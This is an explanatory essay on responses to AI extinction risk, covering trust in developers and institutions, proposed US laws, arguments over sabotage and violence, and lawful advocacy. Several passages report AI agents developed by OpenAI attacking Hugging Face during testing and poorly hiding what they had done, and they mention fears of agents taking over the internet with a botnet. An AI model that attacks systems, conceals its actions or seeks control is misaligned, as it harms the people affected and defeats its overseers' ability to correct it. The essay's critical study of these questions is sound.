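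Goertzel's argument answers the claim that a superintelligence would have arbitrary goals. It is weaker against the claim that current training methods produce goals nobody chose, because a developer can try to instill human values and fail. Goertzel also has little faith in those methods, since he thinks large language models lack the design needed for human-level AGI. His team is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of self-reflection and moral agency, though he says even that would not guarantee safety. If a frontier developer reached superintelligence with today's methods, much of his reassurance would not apply.

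He also rejects the idea that intelligence and values are independent, which would mean that an extremely clever system could have almost any goal. He argues that in practice the two develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do.

The pattern has exceptions. Octopuses are clever, but they are mostly solitary and sometimes eat each other. Humans, despite their compassion, have wiped out many species. Mammals care for their young and many live in groups, so they may have evolved compassion for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Goertzel adds that developers can already influence language models' values through training. That is encouraging, but it suggests that a model's values depend on how people train it rather than on its intelligence.

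Goertzel's remaining hope is decentralisation. He thinks AGI is less likely to pursue one group's narrow goals if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it, and that open development should make it safer, as it often does with ordinary software. The comparison with software works less well if people each build their own system instead of examining the same one. If 20 groups each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. Goertzel wants shared control, but anyone who can download a system can also change it and run it alone.

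Goertzel doesn't trust powerful companies. He fears that frightening people about AGI will give a small elite control of it or drive its development underground.

Wood's more ambitious hope, that an AI might work out morality for itself, depends on three premises:

1. Some moral truths hold for every intelligent being.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them.
3. Knowing them would motivate the system to act on them.
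4. So a sufficiently intelligent system would behave morally, even if its developers had failed to teach it to.

Philosophers have argued over the first premise for centuries, and Wood acknowledges that it is an assumption. Even if it is true, his comparison with AlphaGo Zero doesn't show how an AI would find moral truths. The program learned Go because every game ended in a win or a loss, but there is no similar result to show whether a moral theory is right.

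The third premise is at least as doubtful, because someone can understand values without caring about them, as con artists do. A defender of the premise could reply that moral truths are different, because anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. But an AI might predict what a moral person would say without making any such judgement itself, and even if it did judge an act to be wrong, it might have a stronger motive to do it anyway.

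Even if both premises are true, the result could be bad for us. For example, if morality required maximizing happiness, a superintelligence might replace humans with beings that were easier to make happy. Wood hopes that the universal values would include human flourishing. It is reasonable to research whether that is likely, but the hope is a poor reason to build a superintelligence before that research is finished.

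Few Americans seem ready to trust AI even with matters much smaller than human survival. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults, 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Concern about errors explains only part of this distrust. When asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human. But these answers are about present-day tools, and someone who distrusts a chatbot's facts might still expect a future system to mean well.

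### Trust in developers

Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else. They see the models first, run most of the tests and can stop training. They are aware of the danger, since they have published safety commitments and their leaders have themselves warned of extinction.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to take the risk of extinction anyway. A company that delays a model for six months of extra testing bears the cost of the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk. If the rivals don't wait, the careful company may lose customers without making the world much safer. So even if every company sincerely wants the industry to slow down, each may keep going.

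AI companies' record since 2025 has disappointed even observers who thought AI would be manageable. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's main failure was not using them.

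Published commitments help only if someone can check them. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They welcomed companies' recent promises of transparency but said the companies still decide how far that transparency goes. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can really tell whether companies follow their own safety commitments.

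Anthropic has long presented itself as a company that would support strict regulation even to its own disadvantage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic contradicted this by circulating to lawmakers a draft bill, later leaked, that was much weaker than a rival proposal and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is a commentator's reading of a discussion draft, which Anthropic could still change. But it shows why sincere concern about extinction, which Anthropic's staff plainly have, does not guarantee that a company will accept limits on itself.

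Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in them and 29% had not much, a total of 74%, while 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. The question did not mention extinction, so some respondents may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or rich executives in general. This distrust is compatible with Politico's finding that about half the public thinks AI leaders believe their own warnings, because people can think the leaders are sincerely worried and still not trust them to handle the danger.

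### Trust in existing institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for relying on regulators, courts, markets and slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society and stayed under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of an AI method from the products that companies build with it and the much slower spread of those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, partly because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction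 to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Slow adoption matters to the extinction argument because it gives people time to find an AI system's faults before giving it power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become increasingly capable, but they would rather limit the power people give it than rely on making a powerful system share our goals. They answer Bostrom's paperclip example with a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

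They think markets would help too, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, they argue, Waymo had a strong safety culture and came out ahead, while safety failures contributed to the decline of Cruise and of Uber's self-driving unit. They admit that markets worked less well for social media, where harm was hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow. They also accept that a company that became powerful enough "might take down civilization with it" when it eventually went bankrupt.

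This case is weakest in assuming that danger begins when customers adopt a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so the caution of hospitals and banks did not prevent the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking.

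They still think events support their belief that the danger will grow gradually. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. That is the best evidence for trusting institutions, but early warnings help only if people use them to prevent something worse.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't make the technology normal, because abrupt change could follow. Narayanan himself sets a similar limit in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. People who warn of extinction expect such a discontinuity, so the two sides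 disagree more about how long AI will remain an ordinary technology than about how institutions handle ordinary technologies.

They also want different things from governments. The journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay but asks what follows if it is wrong. He thinks AI's dangers are unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such controls would be costly and would not last. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that rivals can match the best models within months.

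They prefer *resilience*, preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures make sense even if AI never escapes human control. But they acknowledge that some other resilience measures, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments may therefore have to decide which danger worries them more before they know which is real.

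Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where both sides agree. Their argument supports trust in what institutions could do more than in what they are doing now.

### What institutions had done by December 2026

Congress was making slow progress on AI legislation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July. It would have required the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models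 but would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the next day that agreement was distant and that Trump still opposed regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) counted 11 AI bills that had passed the committee stage, none of which had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that existed by 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

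| Proposal | Backers | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models' unintended actions cause to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |

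The proposals were stronger than those of the summer, which is some evidence that institutions respond to warnings, but they may not respond fast enough. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, companies would not have had to follow most of it until July 2028. That would be quick for an ordinary technology but slow if Coxon is right about the end of the decade.

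The White House moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that the administration was already, in effect, requiring approval before models were released. But a president can drop such a policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Kapoor and Narayanan treat relying on executive power alone as one sign of an extraordinary intervention, because it avoids the usual democratic checks.

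On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan think companies should be liable for what their agents do, and a judgment against OpenAI could make every developer more careful. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company could pay damages greater than everything it owns. Liability protects against extinction only indirectly, by making companies fix the faults behind smaller accidents first.

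Even before the summer, in the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, and 13% said it was doing enough. The question measures satisfaction with what the government has done, not trust in its ability to manage AI. Someone could think officials are competent but doing too little, or want them to do more while doubting that they would do it well. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The wording didn't specify who would set the standards, so the result shows support for outside control but not necessarily confidence in the federal government.

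### Earned trust and leaving it to others

Passengers can reasonably board planes without understanding jet engines because airlines have a long safety record, inspectors check it, and regulators can ground an airline that falls short. It would be reasonable to extend the same trust to AI developers with a similar record and similar supervision, but in 2026 they had neither. Someone who trusted them anyway might still turn out to be right, just as a passenger on an uninspected plane usually lands safely.

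Much apparent trust may be only an assumption that someone else is dealing with the problem. Voters suppose that experts have a plan, legislators wait to see whether companies' promises work, and company heads ask governments for rules that would also bind their rivals. Each group has a fair excuse for waiting, but if they all wait, the work can go undone. The voters' assumption is the easiest to check, and by Hubinger's account, Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

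Trust that has been earned also holds up when people ask awkward questions. Wood's discussion of trust on dw2 includes a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that nuclear engineers are expected to ask what would happen if a reactor's molten sodium met water. Russell compared people who would rather not discuss how AI could fail to the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

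## Proposals to sabotage AI development, and violence

Some people who believe the warnings trust neither AI companies nor governments to act on them, and think someone should stop AI development by force. Wood classed several such ideas as sabotage. He wrote on dw2 that he would not repeat others he had seen online because they "come close to acts of terrorism". The ideas differ so much that an argument for one often doesn't support another.

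| Proposal or act | Who proposed or did it | Authority to use force | Sabotage in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a treaty by force | Yudkowsky, 2023 | States, within the limits of international law | The treaty is not, but an airstrike would be |
| Damaging a rival state's AI project to deter it | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | States, on doubtful legal grounds | Yes |
| Paying researchers to stop | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Not needed | No, only in Wood's loose sense |
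| Employees disabling their own project | A commenter on Wood's essay, 2023 | None | Yes |
| Private destruction of property | Vandals in Montreal, 2026 | None | Yes, if they meant to stop AI development |
| Attacks on people | Allegedly a 20-year-old Texan, 2026 | None | Yes, if meant to stop AI development, but above all a crime against a person |

Employees who resign, as Coxon did, or refuse to work on a model withdraw their own labour but leave the project intact, so they are not saboteurs.

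### Enforcing a treaty

In March 2023, a month after Wood's essay, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would agree to limit computing power and track specialised chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

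Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force and that he preferred to say so openly. Governments would use the force he described, and a country could avoid it by not building the cluster. This is very different from encouraging readers to attack a data centre themselves, which he has said would not work.

Governments' authority to carry out such a strike is less clear than the article suggests. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, and the United States and China could each veto permission for a strike on their own data centres. Israel called its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor self-defence, but the Council unanimously condemned it.

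Even a lawful strike might not be worth the danger. If it carried a 5% risk of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 50 million lives. If the strike removed the whole risk of extinction from AI, it would save an expected 240 million lives on the AI specialists' median estimate of 3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, but only about 30 million on the superforecasters' 0.38%. Destroying one data centre would remove only part of that risk. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about Yudkowsky's proposal, which will seem moderate to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and reckless to someone who puts the risk below 1%.

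### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a role for sabotage that needs no treaty. They argued that a state that built superintelligence first might either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Because either outcome would harm the rivals, they would have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper argues that if every great power knows this, none gains by racing.

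Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term *mutual assured AI malfunction* for deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. The threats would range from covert cyberattacks to open strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to say in advance what they would treat as a provocation, keep large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of their AI work.

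The analogy has several weak points. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe because it consists mostly of software and ideas inside a company. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could miss a real breakthrough, or could launch an attack in response to an imaginary one. The Hugging Face incident supports his objection. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks after the first sign of what its own agents were doing to decide to stop them, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside the company.

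Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nobody has defined how far a project can go before rivals would sabotage it, and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival for long. Two past attacks on nuclear programmes support the second point. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme.

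Defenders of the proposal can answer that deterrence has often worked even when red lines were vague, and that the worm didn't start a war. A year's delay could also be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But as the threat grew, states would have reason to protect their AI projects better, which would give their rivals a reason to strike early, while they still could. So the theory is more convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm.

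### Ten projects, one of them deadly

A commenter on Wood's essay, using the name Nikos Helios, made the best argument for private sabotage in this debate. It concerns people who find themselves working on something with a "not insignificant chance" of ending humanity.

1. Suppose ten people sabotage ten such projects, and it later turns out that only one project was truly dangerous.
2. The world has then lost nine harmless projects.
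3. If nobody had acted, humanity would have died out.
4. So each of the ten should sabotage their project, even though most of them will be wrong.

The argument deserves a serious answer because it is often reasonable to accept some false alarms. A food company will recall thousands of safe jars to catch a few poisoned ones. But the company is recalling its own jars, and it can be fairly sure that a jar it has destroyed won't poison anyone.

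Wood replied that humanity's survival can't override every other consideration. He pointed out that killing everyone with an IQ above 85 might also prevent AGI, and that nobody would accept that. The commenter objected that disabling software is a different type of action from killing people. That is true, but the argument as stated doesn't include this distinction. It compares a limited loss with an unlimited one, and any limited loss, including a few deaths, looks small beside extinction.

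The commenter then gave a smaller case, in which a programmer realises that her chief executive may be about to use the company's software to replace democracy with a private dictatorship, and asked whether she should campaign for safeguards or disable the software. Wood agreed that she should disable it, but replied that fear of the worst outcome would justify any surrender, such as letting Vladimir Putin have whatever he wants in Ukraine, Moldova, Latvia or Poland because he might start a nuclear war.

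The dictatorship example is persuasive because of details the AI case lacks. The programmer knows who is planning what and can end the danger by disabling one piece of software. An engineer at a frontier AI developer has only a disputed forecast about a future system, and several other companies are trying to build the same thing.

Those other companies make *displacement* likely, meaning that the work moves elsewhere. Suppose a saboteur sets the leading developer back by a year while the next is two months behind. The most dangerous system then arrives only about two months late. If the second company is less careful, the delay may not be an improvement. The sabotaged company would probably also restrict access to its systems, which would make independent safety research harder.

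In the ten-projects argument, attacking nine projects by mistake is justified because stopping the tenth saves humanity. Gaining two months is a much smaller benefit, though a saboteur could still consider it worthwhile. The argument also omits any harm from the mistaken attacks beyond the loss of the nine projects. One of those projects might have produced the research that would have made the tenth safe.

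*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when any member of a group can take an action alone. The action happens if just one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the person most likely to act is the one who has overestimated its value the most. The group will therefore act too often, even if everyone in it is intelligent and well-meaning.

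If 100 people could each sabotage an AI project that ought to be left alone, and each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to do it, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The commenter's rule, under which it "doesn't matter if they're wrong", would presumably make people less cautious. If it raised each person's chance of a mistake to 5%, the chance of at least one attack would be over 99%.

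Real people read the same articles and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent, and the true figure could be lower. But when one person makes a mistake, more of the others may make it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position discuss the decision with the others or accept the group's judgement, which is hard for someone planning a crime in secret.

Critics could reply that AI companies are the real unilateralists, since several developers could each build superintelligence, and the most optimistic of them may go first and expose everyone else to the consequences. This is a good point, and close to Coxon's complaint that no private company should take the gamble. But it supports collective control over the decision to build, and adding more people who each decide alone makes the problem worse. Someone who believes that humanity will perish without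 advanced AI, perhaps in a pandemic that AI could have stopped, could also use the commenter's rule to justify sabotaging the campaign for a pause.

The commenter thought the rule would be unnecessary if programmers were braver. They wrote that it was tempting to believe many software people would inevitably destroy a dangerous project, and so to sleep at night, but added, "I know software people."

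### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's property in San Francisco. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's sworn account, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the bomb, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate. It also alleges that about an hour and a half later he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

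He was carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written. Villalobos reports that the first part says he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and lists names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. It says he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. The second part, headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman, in case Altman survived.

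Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted damage to property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes federal prosecutor Craig Missakian as saying he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. California has brought eight charges, according to Courthouse News. They include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. PBS reports that the state charges could bring a sentence of 19 years to life.

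He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had earlier called it "a property crime at best" (*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026), and the defence said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to AP. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives thought a young woman who had phoned his hotel to arrange a late checkout might have helped him, and were trying to identify her.

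He next appeared in court on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Ward said that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for a mental health programme instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing that for the time being.

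If the document is his, he was thinking about extinction and feared it, but that doesn't establish what caused the attack. A person with psychosis may fix on whatever frightening idea is in the news, and might have found another target in a different year. The attack may also have required both the illness and the idea. A trial may establish what he did and intended, but it probably won't show which explanation is right.

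### Attacks with other motives

In September 2026, about a week after Coxon's resignation, around ten people smashed the windows of a Montreal building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and covered its walls in graffiti. Vandals also damaged a nearby building used by an unnamed AI company. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, connects the vandalism with "anxiety over an AI doomsday" but reports nothing that establishes the motive. The slogan he quotes, "burn the data centers", could come from someone worried about extinction, electricity bills or jobs. Mila would be an odd target for people who fear extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of it.

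Other attacks have had little to do with extinction. In Indianapolis, someone fired shots through a city councillor's home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Councillors have a say in whether data centers are built locally, but not in whether OpenAI builds superintelligence. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, finds that some of the most threatening language appears around such local decisions.

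The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) reported that online threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the previous year. It listed ethical, environmental, economic and religious motives. Fear of extinction might count as an ethical motive, but attributing every threat against a data centre to extinction warnings would greatly exaggerate the warnings' effect.

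AI can also be a minor theme in violence that is mainly about something else. AlterNet mentions two self-described "ecofascists" who attacked a mosque in San Diego and gave "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made content) as one of their motives. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams, distinguishes such violence from movements whose whole aim is to destroy AI or industrial technology. Both draw on the ideas of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who argued that technology had escaped human control and left people badly adapted to the society it created, and who wanted to bring down the industrial system. People who warn of extinction from AI usually want to keep the rest of modern technology, and many of them work in technology.

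### Whether warnings lead to violence

Warnings could plausibly contribute to violence. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone, and that lawful methods are too slow to stop them, may see hurting them as self-defence. The document in the Altman case appears to follow this reasoning. But there is little evidence that the warnings have this effect on more than a handful of people.

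Abrams cites a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found a "robust association" in American adults between fear of technology and approval of political violence. But fear of technology covers much more than fear of extinction, and it may not be what leads people to approve of violence. People who already feel that society is against them may be more likely both to fear new technology and to approve of violence. Abrams also argues from selected cases that anti-technology posts can draw people towards violence. Such cases can show that this happens, but not how many people see the same posts without being drawn towards violence.

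Polls on support for political violence tend to overstate it. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and colleagues found that existing estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5%. When they described specific acts clearly and accounted for inattentive respondents, their own median was 2.9%. A poll asking whether violence against AI companies is ever justified would have the same problems, and would need equally careful wording before its results could be used to estimate the number of potential attackers.

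In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, which would be more than 40 million Americans. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief is nearly useless for identifying dangerous people. But if it led even one believer in ten million to violence, there would be four attacks. A tiny average effect could therefore still put the people named on the lists in real danger.

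Enthusiasm for AI may also contribute to violence. The National (2026) quotes the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who blames "AI evangelism", in which business leaders describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything. He thinks this can create desperation in people already vulnerable to extremism. Someone who feels powerless may hear little difference between boasts that nobody can stop AI and warnings that nobody is stopping it. SFist (2026) reports that Altman suggested a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a part in the attack on his home, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

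Researchers disagree about emphasis more than about the facts. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism", and quotes Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. This is sensible advice, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is frightening however calmly he states it, and concealing it would leave the public less able to decide what to do. A speaker can still describe the danger without calling developers murderers, and can suggest lawful ways to respond. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) assesses the chance that attacks will escalate but also warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat. People may lose faith in peaceful methods if officials treat their peaceful objections as extremism.

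Campaign groups have their own reasons to prevent violence, which would endanger people and discredit their cause. PauseAI requires its protesters to remain peaceful and obey the law. Stop AI is more confrontational and practises civil disobedience, but it is also committed to nonviolence. In November 2025 it expelled an organiser, saying that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also kept him from the money and alerted the police, fearing that he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that week because of a reported threat. Activists who shared the organiser's fear of extinction were best placed to notice that he might be dangerous, and they would have been less likely to call the police if they had expected to be treated as suspects.

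## Advocacy for slowing, regulating or stopping advanced AI

Most people who act on a fear of extinction from AI stay within the law. They research ways to make AI safer, lobby politicians, march, resign from their jobs or draft treaties. All of this is advocacy, whether they want to stop AI development or make it go better.

The campaign groups are small. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people and was the group's largest protest up to then. The post also reports that a three-person team at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures.

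In September 2025 two activists began hunger strikes, Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals stopped too.

### Blocking a door, and other boundary cases

Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Blocking a door is usually unlawful, so it isn't advocacy in the sense used here. It resembles sabotage because it obstructs a company, but saboteurs rely on obstruction instead of persuasion. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the act would achieve anything if nobody heard about it. Someone who secretly cuts the power to a training run has delayed it even if the company blames a storm. A dozen people who sit in a doorway for an hour delay very little,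 so their protest achieves little without cameras or a trial to publicize it.

Most such blockades are civil disobedience, in which people break the law openly to persuade others and accept the risk of arrest. If the protesters returned every day until nobody could work, they would be stopping the work directly rather than through persuasion, and "sabotage" would be the better word.

A hunger strike is easier to classify because it is normally lawful and works by persuasion, though it puts far more pressure on its target than a letter does. Resigning counts as advocacy only if the person uses it to change something, as Coxon did by publicly explaining his reasons. An engineer quietly leaving for a less worrying job does not count. Company heads can also be advocates when they ask for rules that would bind their own companies, even if critics suspect a commercial motive.

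### What the advocates want

| Demand | Who makes it | When development could continue |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence for now | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Once there is good reason to think it safe |
| A managed pace | Amodei and, if it becomes necessary, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter | Throughout, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up |
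| Safety standards without a halt | Consumer groups and many legislators | Whenever a developer meets the standards |

The best-known demand for a ban is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Under the ban, nobody could develop superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By mid-2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

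Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban. Hardin quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as calling it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". It would still amount to a ban if no one could meet its conditions. Scientists might agree on safety one day, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support is enough, so a government could use it to justify a short delay or a permanent ban.

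Hardin's announcement also shows how campaigners can overstate poll results. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll had found that 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The other 95% must include people who wanted ordinary regulation or had no opinion. The 64% in the same poll who wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement on safety are a fairer measure of support.

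The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is much more cautious. Its signatories warned that AI which helps to build better AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not say that anyone should use these tools yet, only that they should be available for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

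This probably helped the letter to spread. The list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Five days later the total was 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but Mowshowitz quotes it as expecting pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future". So the signatures are good evidence that many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they wanted to slow down in July.

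By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing for pacing the development of advanced AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

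Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Competition law complicates the second step because it restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and Amodei thinks some of that step would need government support.

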